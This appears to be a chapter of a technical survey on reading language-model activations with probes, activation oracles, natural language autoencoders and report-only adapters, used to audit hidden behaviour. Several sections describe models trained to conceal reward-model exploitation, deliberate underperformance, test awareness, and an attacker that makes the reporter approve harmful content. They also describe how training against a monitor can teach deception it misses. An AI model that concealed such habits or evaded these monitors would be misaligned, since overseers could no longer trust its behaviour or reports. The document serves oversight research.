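The methods in the previous section all trained the weights that produce the answers. A separate reader leaves those weights unchanged. Researchers run a finished model on many inputs, save its activations, and train a second set of weights, the reader, to turn those activations into a report. The saved activations are fixed during this training, so backpropagation updates the reader but can't reach the model that produced them. The gradient of the reader's loss with respect to the main model's weights is therefore zero, whatever the value of λ.

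Freezing the model prevents accuracy loss, behavioural drift and internal change, as long as nothing feeds the reader's output back into the model. A stop-gradient gives a weaker guarantee, because the backbone behind it keeps training and can come to depend on the head, as happened in the robot model. The reader can still misdescribe the frozen model, just as the translator could when it worked from a fixed solver's text.

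### Linear probes and control tasks

The simplest reader is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Suppose the lender's engineers train a probe to predict, from the network's activations, whether an applicant lives in a marked-down area, and it is right 95% of the time. The network may compute which areas to mark down, and the probe may be detecting the result. Or the activations may just contain the raw postcode, and the probe has learned which postcodes are marked down. In that case, the network itself might never distinguish marked-down areas from others.

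*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to tell these apart. Hewitt and Liang studied probes that identify a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. ELMo can't have computed these tags, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

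| Probe | Real tags, % | Random tags, % | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes do equally well on the real task, but the large one could have done nearly as well on a task it had to learn entirely by itself, so its score is weak evidence about ELMo. In the lender's case, the engineers would give each postcode a random label and check whether the probe learned those labels too.

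Selectivity also depends on the activations, which makes it harder to interpret. Probes on ELMo's second layer were slightly less accurate than probes on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes the word's identity easier to read, which helps a probe memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Low selectivity is a reason to check a probe further, but it doesn't prove that the probe has learned the task by itself.

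Researchers still use control tasks, adapted to whatever shortcut a probe could take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will make an activation patch succeed. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position in the reasoning. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for another.

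Even a selective probe shows only that the information is present. The lender's network might compute which areas are marked down without using the result in its decision. To find out, engineers would have to alter that part of the activations and check whether the decision changes, which they can do without retraining the network.

Some simple readers need no labelled examples. The J++ lens is one linear map per layer, computed by measuring how small changes in the activations would affect the model's later output. It reads out concepts that the model represents partway through its reasoning. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe it as preliminary work. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses individual neurons as detectors. These generally find harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than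 classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Readers that answer in words

A probe tests for one thing, which someone has to choose in advance. This is a serious limitation when looking for reasoning that a model didn't write down, and such reasoning is becoming more common. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published in December, Lindsey (2026) gives this trend as a reason why the interpretability team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 18 months. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey concludes that methods for inspecting activations directly are more urgent.

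Activation oracles are language models that take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained one for each of four models. Each oracle starts as a copy of the target, and its prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as whether a film review is positive. After the copy's second layer, the researchers add a stored activation v to the copy's own activation h at each placeholder:

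h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|

The fraction keeps the direction of v but sets its length to 1, and multiplying by |h| gives the added part the same length as the copy's own activation. Activations from any layer are therefore added at a size the copy can handle.

The training data had about a million examples of three kinds: questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no classification questions, and requests to predict the words just before or after the activations. All the activations came from the original model. Training took 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor for an 8-billion-parameter model, and 90 hours on a newer one for a 70-billion-parameter model.

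Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that others had trained to keep secrets. Twenty of these models gave hints about a secret word but never stated it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that followed encoded instructions without revealing them, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method 52%. The researchers acknowledge that the oracles often guess wrongly, and that they answer even with little evidence because they were not trained to express uncertainty.

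Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to reduce the invented and vague answers. Their most useful change was to the training questions. They had a language model split a chain of thought in two and write a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first part but might be answerable from its activations. Together, their changes raised the oracle's score on their own benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where zero is chance. The oracles still frequently invent details.

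Asking repeatedly helps identify reliable answers. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When the group took ten answers and kept only cases where at least eight agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of cases remained. An operator could use this filter to reduce false alarms, but would get no answer most of the time.

### Explaining features and interventions

The correct answer to an oracle's question usually comes from the text. Li, Guo and colleagues instead took their correct answers from experiments on the target model, which makes the explanations closer to a description of the computation. They trained explainers on three kinds of question:

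1. What kind of input activates a given feature, meaning a direction in the model's activations?
2. How would the output change if an activation from another input replaced this one?
3. How would the answer change without a hint in the question?

A language model scored how closely each feature description matched a reference label. A second test, which didn't use the labels, used the description to predict where the feature would be active in a text, and measured how well the predictions correlated with its real activity. The group also applied this second test to whole activations, which the explainers hadn't trained on. The table gives results for explaining Llama-3.1-8B, with both scores scaled so that 100 is perfect.

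| Explainer | Match with label | Correlation, whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the same model) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

A copy of the model explained it better than Qwen or the much larger Llama did, especially on whole activations. The researchers call this advantage privileged access, but Llama-3-8B, an earlier version of the target, did just as well as the copy. The larger Llama also improved from 12.6 to 33.8 on whole activations when the researchers first trained a conversion between the two models' activations. The advantage therefore seems to come from having activations in a similar format, not from being the same model.

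The other two questions have exact answers, so the group could check the explanations directly. With Qwen3-8B as the target, a trained copy of it was completely right about the effect of removing a hint 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for a trained Llama and 8.9% for an untrained Qwen. For the effect of replacing activations, the figures were 64.0%, 54.1% and 5.0%.

Because the target stayed fixed, these scores are direct evidence about the original model. They don't show whether a trained copy could still describe its own behaviour, a question Guo's later experiments on introspective coupling addressed.

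### Natural language autoencoders

The readers so far need questions, and most need correct answers too. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, remove both requirements by testing whether a description contains enough information to rebuild the activation. The system uses three copies of a model:

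1. The target, which stays frozen, reads some text, and the researchers save one activation vector from a middle-to-late layer.
2. The verbaliser receives that vector in place of a word and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor receives only the description and outputs a vector.

The verbaliser and reconstructor are trained to make the rebuilt vector as close as possible to the saved one. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent, and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to smaller reconstruction errors.

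The researchers report the share of the activations' variance that the system recovers. Suppose an activation is 2 for half of all inputs and 6 for the other half, so its mean is 4 and its variance is 4. If the descriptions allow the reconstructor to output 3 for the first half and 5 for the second, the average squared error is 1, and the system recovers 1 − 1/4 = 75% of the variance. When a network predicts its own activations without a stop-gradient, it can also reduce the error by moving 2 and 6 closer together. In this system the activations are fixed, so the error can fall only if the descriptions carry more information or the reconstructor makes better use of them.

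This objective doesn't require readable text, and some early runs produced gibberish that the reconstructor could still decode. The group therefore first trained both copies on summaries in which another Claude model described what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each text. After this training alone, the copies recovered 30–40% of the variance, and reinforcement learning raised the figure to 60–80%. To check for a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

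One test gave causal evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit" as a likely rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, reconstructed a vector from each version, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" in about half of the attempts. The intervention lasts for one run and leaves the weights unchanged.

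A harder test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models and hide that it was doing so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an automated auditor without access to the training data identified this motive in 12–15% of attempts when it had the descriptions, and in less than 3% when it did not, even with other interpretability tools.

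The descriptions also suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 often represents that it is being tested without mentioning it. Signs of this appeared on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark and 16% of the time in a test of destructive actions, compared with less than 1% of ordinary use. Nobody can check these figures directly, but the researchers showed that they move in the expected direction. For example, rewriting test questions to look more realistic lowered the figures or left them unchanged. The absolute numbers still mean little, because the researchers counted a transcript if any description of its 50 sampled tokens mentioned a test, and sampling more tokens would have given higher figures.

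Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions contain many false details. For the couplet, the verbaliser produced the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. For a passage on Korean history, its description included a historical source that wasn't in the passage. Claims about the general theme were right more often than specific claims, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were right more often than those that didn't. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

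The training objective helps to explain these false details. If the verbaliser always names the same king when a text is about Korean history, the reconstructor can learn that the name means "Korean history". The name then improves reconstruction even when it is false, so the objective doesn't penalise it. The group's results partly fit this account. Deleting true claims damaged reconstruction most, but deleting false claims on a related subject did more damage than deleting false claims on an unrelated one. Readers can check a quotation against the text, but they can't check a claim about the model's reasoning that way.

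### Whose knowledge the reader reports

A reader that is itself a language model might answer from its existing knowledge rather than from the activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on questions that earlier studies had used to evaluate readers, such as naming a country's currency. It compared a trained reader of Llama's activations with an ordinary copy of Llama that was given only the text. Both averaged 64%. With another model, Ministral, the text-only copy scored 68% and the trained reader 61%. Good scores on these questions therefore don't show that a reader has extracted any information from the activations that wasn't in the input text.

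The group then taught the target facts the readers couldn't know, about invented people with invented foods, sports and countries. The readers scored zero on every attribute. After the researchers taught a reader similar facts, it scored 15–33%. But it also scored 12–45% when the activations came from a model that had never learned those facts. A faithful reader should have failed there, because the activations could not have supplied the answers. Guessing may explain part of this, since each attribute in the larger version of the data had at most ten possible values.

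In a partial reply, Karvonen and colleagues recreated a version of this test in which a person's name gives no clue to the answer, and used oracles trained only on the original model. Oracle training raised accuracy from about 5% to about 14% for the open models, and accuracy reached 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The answers were in neither the prompt nor the oracle's training data, so some of them must have come from the activations. The secret-word results support the same conclusion. Readers can convey information that isn't in the text, but most of their answers on this test were wrong.

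The most practical safeguard is to put the same question to a model that is given only the text. Bauer and colleagues did this when asking why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The original oracle scored 2.10 out of 5 with activations from the last 50 tokens, which was above the text-only model, and 1.26 with activations from only the last token.

In the audit using natural language autoencoders, the verbaliser started as a copy of the altered Haiku model, whose training had included a made-up research paper. When the verbaliser named the paper's university, the information could therefore have come from the activation or from the verbaliser's own weights. Either source would be useful to an auditor who wants to know what the target has learned, because the copy inherited the knowledge from the target. Which source it was matters more to someone who wants to know what the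 target was using when it gave a particular answer.

### Information the reader misses

Training a backbone only on its main task doesn't push it to store information in a form that is easy to decode. Kapoor's confidence probes, for example, required training through the model to get good results on open-ended questions. A larger reader can decode more complicated arrangements, and Fraser-Taliente's group suggests that its verbaliser may find information that linear probes miss. But the control tasks show that a more powerful reader can also work out more of the answer itself instead of reading it from the model. Changes that help a reader find hidden information therefore tend to make it harder for a developer to be confident that the reader isn't adding its own, and vice versa.

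Results also depend on which layers the activations come from. Bauer and colleagues got better results by reading a layer 62% of the way through the model instead of its midpoint, and better still by reading five neighbouring layers. In the Haiku audit, someone who read only the layer two-thirds of the way through would have missed the motive, because descriptions from that layer mentioned only individual habits that exploit flaws in reward models. Descriptions from just before the midpoint mentioned the flaws themselves.

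Some information may be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour. The model might be unable to describe the trigger, and a reader built from a copy of the model could have the same limitation, even if other tools can detect the trigger. A simple probe would be a useful second check. It takes less compute, and Bauer and colleagues found that oracles with extra training on a set of narrow tasks consistently failed to beat linear probes on those tasks.

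These are reasons not to treat a reader's failure to report something as evidence that it is absent. They support co-training less strongly, because training the backbone to be readable might put the information into a form the reader can use but could also change which information the backbone uses.

### When the model changes and the reader doesn't

A reader learns what the activations of one model mean. If developers update that model, the same activation may mean something else. Suppose the lender trains a reader on the original network, in which one hidden unit is active for marked-down postcodes. A later update makes that unit respond to the branch instead, but the reader still outputs "postcode". The postcode and the branch always match in the old applications, so the usual tests would show no drop in the reader's accuracy.

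Readers seem to keep working after modest updates to the model. Karvonen's oracles were trained only on original models, and all their successes at uncovering secrets were on fine-tuned versions. The group also gave the oracles the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning on, for example, risky financial advice. An auditing agent could, on average, identify the subject from the oracles' answers, though the oracles had never been trained on such differences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their readers transfer well between versions of a model, but they didn't study this carefully. Readers may transfer because fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining, as Shone and Dunlap found.

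New knowledge in the target model is harder for a reader to handle. The readers that scored zero on invented people were tested on a target that had learned something they hadn't. An update that teaches a model new facts or goals may therefore cause the reader to fail on what the auditor most wants to find.

Retraining after each update is practical for probes and oracles. It takes more compute for natural language autoencoders; the reinforcement-learning stage for a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. A developer could first test the old reader on the new model, using planted information with known answers, and retrain the reader only if it fails. An auditor reviewing last year's decisions needs the old model and the reader trained on it, so the lender should keep both.

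### When the reader's output becomes a reward

The separation lasts only while the reader's output has no effect on the model's training. Suppose the lender wants the network to stop using postcodes. The engineers freeze the reader, add a penalty whenever it reports that the postcode mattered, and let the gradient pass through the reader into the backbone. In the simplified network, the postcode weight starts at 0.8 and the branch weight at 0, and the penalty grows with the postcode weight. Training can eliminate the penalty by swapping the two weights, which changes no score in the training data. The reader then correctly reports that the network no longer uses the postcode, but the network still treats people differently according to where they live.

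Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect even if no gradient passes through the reader. Suppose a model writes four responses to a request, and the reader reports an intention to deceive in three of them. Training makes the fourth more likely. That response may be honest, or it may be just as deceptive but come from activations that the reader misinterprets. The reward is the same in both cases, so training can favor deception that the reader misses as well as honesty.

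Li, Guo and colleagues suggest deliberately giving up the separation by training a model's behaviour to match its explanations. Those explanations might describe what the model ought to do even when they are wrong about what it does. If the lender's network uses the postcode but its explanation gives income as the reason, this training would push the network to use income. An operator might well prefer that network, but the explanation would no longer be an independent check, because training would have removed the disagreements between explanation and behaviour that could have revealed a problem.

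A reader's reports can also affect later models more slowly, when people use them to correct training data. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered some English questions in Russian, the reader's descriptions contained references to Russian long before the reply. This led Anthropic to find faulty training examples whose prompts had been translated into English while the replies were left in the original language. The risk is much smaller than when the reader's score is used as a reward, because people confirm the cause before acting and the model doesn't receive thousands of small corrections from that score.

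The compute needed to run the most detailed readers currently limits their use as rewards. A natural language autoencoder writes hundreds of tokens for each activation, and Anthropic considers it impractical for large-scale monitoring during training. Probes take much less compute, so developers will probably be tempted to train against them first. A developer who trains against one reader could keep a second out of training and use it only for checks. If the first reader reports less deception over time but the second doesn't, the model has probably learned to avoid detection. If both report less, the model may still be deceptive, because two readers trained on the same activations may miss the same things.

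## Adapters switched on only for the report

With an adapter, the model that gave the answer can write the report itself, whereas a separate reader has to learn to interpret another network's activations. The model answers with its original weights, W, then writes its report with W + Δ, where Δ is a small correction added by the adapter. Training for the report changes only Δ.

Operators can check on their own systems that ordinary answers stay the same. In *Glance*, Metinov and Arziev (2026) gave a 9-billion-parameter language model an adapter that scores how relevant a passage is to a question. They alternated 20 times between scoring with the adapter on and answering a question with it off, and the answer was identical every time. When they left the adapter on during a test of factual questions, the average answer shrank from 3.1 words to 2.5. Ordinary answers are therefore guaranteed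 to stay the same only if the software switches the adapter off for each one.

### Split personality training

Dietz and colleagues published the best-known version of this design, split personality training, in February 2026. A report takes five steps:

1. The model answers the user with the adapter off.
2. The software replaces the marker that would end the model's turn with a special marker, and switches the adapter on.
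3. The software adds an instruction to review the answer for a particular fault, such as flattery.
4. The model writes a review and ends it with a flag, PASS or FAIL.
5. The software deletes the special marker and everything after it before the conversation continues.

Honesty training made GPT-4.1 follow developers' instructions less often when it changed weights the model also uses for ordinary answers. With an adapter that is switched on only for the report, developers can make the reviewer as suspicious as they like without making ordinary answers more cautious.

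Correct reviews for training are hard to obtain because nobody knows exactly why a model gave a particular answer. Dietz's group had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write tasks, each with two sets of background instructions. For a task about giving feedback on an essay, one set might be neutral and the other might tell the model not to upset the user. The model being trained responded under each set, and Claude compared the responses before writing a review. Claude could therefore see the effect of the instructions, which would not be visible from one response alone. The final data had 28,321 examples on 11 topics, from six models in three families.

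The main test used a version of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had trained to have a concealed habit. The model added certain details to its answers because it had learned they would earn a higher score, and it denied doing so. The scoring preferences were invented, so an outsider could notice the odd details but not know the reason for them. Half of the responses showed the habit.

Dietz and colleagues trained some adapters on responses from ordinary Llama and others on responses from the test model itself. For the test model's responses, they left out the four topics closest to the concealed habit. They also trained each kind of adapter with and without a mask, which keeps the adapter off until the model reaches the special marker.

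| Reviewer | Training responses from | Mask | Affected responses flagged, % | Clean responses passed, % | Average, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test model, no adapter | – | – | 0.0 | 100.0 | 50.0 |
| Ordinary Llama, no adapter | – | – | 46.1 | 98.3 | 72.2 |
| Test model with adapter | ordinary Llama | no | 96.6 | 95.3 | 96.0 |
| Test model with adapter | test model | no | 96.3 | 95.6 | 96.0 |
| Test model with adapter | ordinary Llama | yes | 78.0 | 91.5 | 84.8 |
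| Test model with adapter | test model | yes | 96.6 | 78.0 | 87.3 |

The group trained each configuration only once because runs on a model this large take a lot of computing time. They also tried two to four wordings of the review instruction for each adapter and reported the best. For adapters trained on the test model's own responses, the wording changed accuracy by up to nine points, about as much as the mask did.

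### What the reporter reads

A language model stores activations called keys and values for each token it processes. For each later token, the model computes a query, compares it with the earlier keys to weight the earlier tokens, and combines their values using those weights. A reporter that runs after the answer can get information about the answer only through these stored keys and values.

With the mask, these are the same activations that produced the answer. Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025), in *Activated LoRA*, describe the same design in general form and prove that every internal state before the adapter switches on is identical to the original model's. Each token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones, so an adapter that starts later can't alter them.

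Without the mask, the model processes the whole conversation again with W + Δ, which changes the keys and values even though the words are the same. Suppose one unit in the lender's network responds to marked-down postcodes, and its activation was 0.8 when the network refused an applicant. A masked reporter would read 0.8. An unmasked reporter would process the application again, and the unit's activation might now be 2.0, making the postcode's influence easier to report. But the adapter might instead strengthen a unit that responds to income, and the report would then cite income even though it hardly affected the refusal.

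The more accurate version of split personality training therefore guarantees an unchanged answer but does not inspect the original activations. It is more like a slightly altered copy of the model reading a transcript. That makes it a reasonable choice for an operator who only wants to catch bad answers, but an auditor who wants to know what produced a particular answer has a reason to prefer the masked version, even if it makes more mistakes.

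Dietz and colleagues suggest that the unmasked adapter does better because it can amplify signs of misbehaviour in the keys, which later queries are compared against. As a simplified example, suppose the strength of a connection between two tokens is key × query, with a key of 2 and a query of 3, and the adapter can add up to 0.5 to each one it can change. Without the adapter, the strength is 2 × 3 = 6. The masked adapter can change only the query, which raises the strength to at most 2 × 3.5 = 7, while the unmasked adapter can change both and raise it to 2.5 × 3.5 = 8.75.

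The mask doesn't seem to hide all the necessary information. The masked adapter trained on the test model's own responses caught 96.6% of affected responses, as many as the best unmasked one, and its low average came from false alarms. The masked adapter trained on ordinary Llama's responses had fewer false alarms but missed more affected responses. Some of the gap may therefore come from how readily each adapter flags FAIL. Comparing the probabilities the adapters assign to FAIL, not just their final flags, would show how much.

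False alarms would matter more in ordinary use, where the habit is probably rarer than in the test. If 10 of 1,000 answers were affected, the unmasked adapter trained on ordinary Llama's responses would flag about 10 affected answers and 47 clean ones. The masked adapter trained on the test model's responses would also flag about 10 affected answers, but 218 clean ones.

Other evidence suggests that masking need not reduce accuracy. Greenewald and colleagues trained masked and unmasked adapters for seven tasks on each of four models, and tried 20 combinations of settings for each. The unmasked adapters scored only 0.6 points higher on average, and the median difference was zero. In a separate test, adapters rated the certainty of a model's answers from 0 to 9, and the average error was 0.49 with the mask and 0.50 without it.

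However, individual results ranged from the masked adapter scoring 51 points lower on one task and model to 37 points higher on another. One training run per configuration is therefore weak evidence that masking lowers performance by 9 to 11 points in split personality training. Greenewald's group also found that masked adapters sometimes need a higher rank, so a larger adapter might close part of the gap.

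Masking also saves time, because the reporter can reuse the keys and values that the model stored while answering. On the longest prompts, this made the adapter respond more than 20 times as fast for most of the models Greenewald and colleagues timed.

Dietz and colleagues propose, but haven't tested, a hybrid that would reserve a small share of the model's neurons for the reporter and keep them inactive while the model answers. During the report, these neurons would process the earlier conversation alongside the original neurons, reading from them without feeding anything back. This would leave the original activations unchanged while still giving the reporter somewhere to prepare the signals it needs.

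### Self-knowledge or visible clues

Even a reporter with access to the original activations might base its verdict on the text. Comparing the test model's adapter with ordinary Llama doesn't settle whether the adapter used information from inside the model. Ordinary Llama flagged only 46.1% of affected responses, but it had not been trained to review answers, so the comparison mixes the effect of training with the effect of self-knowledge.

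*Ablating Split Personality Training*, a follow-up by a member of the original team, tested whether the adapter draws on privileged self-knowledge or classifies the visible text. An adapter trained the same way on ordinary Llama, which had never learned the concealed habit, caught the affected responses about as well as one trained on the test model. The author concludes that this result fits a text classifier better than privileged self-knowledge. Asking for the review as an ordinary follow-up question worked at least as well as invoking a second personality. Training the adapter to give only the flag, without a written review, changed average accuracy on the concealed habit by less than 0.1 points.

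The written reviews did contain some inside knowledge, though. The test model's reviews mentioned "reward" 10.8% of the time, compared with 0.5% for ordinary Llama's. In one example, the test model cited the invented study from which it had learned the scoring preferences, while ordinary Llama said only that the answer contained irrelevant padding. Both reviews get the same credit if only the PASS or FAIL flag is scored. To test for self-knowledge, researchers would have to score the reasons the model gives, especially those an outsider couldn't have guessed.

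Dietz's group also measured self-knowledge another way, using a smaller model, Gemma. They swapped the background instructions between responses, so a flattering response might appear under neutral instructions. This reduced accuracy by 9.2 points when Gemma had trained on and reviewed its own responses, and by 4.5 points when it had trained on and reviewed those of a different model, Qwen. Gemma cannot remember the reasoning behind Qwen's responses, so the group attributes the remaining 4.7 points to self-knowledge. This assumes that the two sets of responses offer equally useful shortcuts, and the group calls the estimate approximate.

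### One adapter for many models

Split personality training is usually used to review a particular answer. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model to describe its general habits. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one model, giving each a known habit, such as mentioning tidal pools in every context. They then trained a single adapter to make any of these copies state its own habit when asked.

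Copy i writes its report with weights W + Δᵢ + A, where W is the original model's weights, Δᵢ is the change that gave the copy its habit, and A is the shared adapter. Training adjusts only A. Because the same A has to produce a different description for each copy, it can't succeed by memorising one. A second stage of training makes accurate descriptions more likely than invented ones. An auditor can then add A to a new fine-tuned version of the same original model.

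The group tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that three of its members had earlier helped train to have unusual habits and not admit them. An automated investigator using the adapter identified the habit 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. Shenoy and colleagues report 44% for activation oracles, the best of the tools that read stored activations. The investigator makes ten guesses about each model and succeeds if any is right, so even a successful audit can include nine wrong guesses.

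Larger models benefited more from the adapter. On new habits of the kinds used in training, the share of correct descriptions rose from 37.7% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% for one with 14 billion. Without the adapter, it stayed below 10% at every size. But in a related experiment, the 14-billion-parameter model's success on AuditBench levelled off at around 10%, even as the training covered more kinds of habit. Much of the gain with size may therefore be limited to familiar kinds of habit.

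A harder test used two deliberately underperforming models that ten earlier detection methods had failed to identify reliably. With the adapter, the models claimed some kind of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of their responses, compared with a false-positive rate of 15.8% on AuditBench models that did not underperform deliberately. The difference could help an auditor decide which models to investigate, but it wouldn't establish that a particular model was underperforming. Many of the reports also described a password that unlocked better performance, a detail from the adapter's training examples that did not apply to these models. Shenoy's group warns that the two models may share some unrelated feature with the training examples, and it had no harmless model of the same kind for comparison.

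The adapter was also worse at reporting habits that were there from the start. The group tested two concealed habits, either adding them after training the adapter or starting the whole procedure from a model that already had one of them. The model described the habits in 22% and 26% of responses when they were added later, but in only 8% and 10% when they were there throughout. Without an adapter, it never admitted either habit. The adapter seems to have learned partly to report what had changed since its own training. This suits a developer who wants to know what fine-tuning added. But if the lender's original network already used postcodes, an adapter trained on variants of that network might often fail to mention it.

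A very small adapter can retrieve much of the same information. On the 14-billion-parameter model, a rank-1 adapter in a single layer achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. Shenoy and colleagues take this as evidence that the model already contains the information and needs only a small change to report it. A smaller adapter may also disturb less of the computation the auditor wants to understand, but nobody seems to have measured this.

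An outside test found the method unreliable. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, applied the published adapter for Qwen3-14B to seven models with planted habits and one without. They asked each model 100 questions, took five responses to each, and counted a question as a hit if any response described the target behaviour. The hit rate ranged from 0% to 100% and averaged 39%. Of all the responses, 59% described a distinctive behaviour that the model did not have. Changing the fine-tuning recipe used to plant one harmless habit, adding French phrases to English replies, lowered the hit rate from 100% to 10%.

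Kutsyk and Zieliński's alternative is a separate adapter for each model, which averaged 66% and invented behaviours in 29% of responses. It requires the model's fine-tuning data. They find the average difference between the model's activations on that data and on ordinary prompts, then train the adapter to keep this pattern active while the model describes itself. The model therefore produces its report from activations that the adapter was trained to push towards the expected habit.

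This could lead a model to repeat what is in the data whether or not it had learned the habit. To check, they trained adapters for one model at several stages of its fine-tuning. The hit rate was at most 8% while the model had barely begun to show the habit, and rose above 50% once it showed the habit consistently. The reports therefore depended on what the model had learned as well as on the data.

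### The scope of the guarantee

Dietz and colleagues state that training the reporter "cannot, by construction, affect the main model's behavior". This is correct for answers that the model gives with the adapter off. Switching the adapter off restores the original computation for every input, which rules out internal change as well as drift and accuracy loss. This is a stronger guarantee than an output anchor provides, because an anchor only discourages drift on the inputs that developers include in training.

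The guarantee does not ensure that the report is true. In split personality training, the reporter was very poor at detecting invented statistics unless its training had included them. Dietz's group suggests that a model may make up a figure without representing it as false, so the reporter would have no hidden knowledge to disclose. The verdict can also contradict the review. The model often described the concealed habit accurately, then argued that it was legitimate and gave a PASS flag.

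The protection works in only one direction, because the reporter reads the conversation and can be misled by it. The group used an automated attacker to search for prompts that would make the model produce harmful content and the reporter approve it. In 30 attempts aimed only at the main model, the reporter never approved harmful content. When the attacker targeted the reporter directly, it succeeded after about four attempts on average. Adding a sentence about possible manipulation to the review instruction protected Qwen through 50 further attempts but didn't help Gemma.

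The guarantee also doesn't cover later training that uses the report. If developers reward the model for PASS flags, they change W, and the model may learn to avoid detection, as it may with a separate reader. Writing answers that persuade the reporter is an especially easy way to do so here. The adapter would also be attached to a model that differs from the one it was trained on.

A report can also change later answers without changing any weights, if it goes back into the conversation. Dietz and colleagues delete the review for this reason. Metinov and Arziev deliberately use a similar effect. Their adapter chooses three of ten passages, and the original model then answers from those three with the adapter off. Answer quality scored 0.729 out of 1, compared with 0.684 when a separate ranking model chose the passages. The answering weights were the same in both cases, but the adapter changed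 what the model read. The effect was helpful here, but a false report could influence later answers in the same way.

An operator can also change what users receive by withholding flagged answers and having the model try again. Suppose half of a model's answers show a concealed habit, and the reporter flags 96.6% of those and passes 95.3% of the clean ones. If the operator repeats each request until an answer passes, only about 3% of the delivered answers will show the habit. Those answers will all be marked PASS, so the operator will need a different test to find them.
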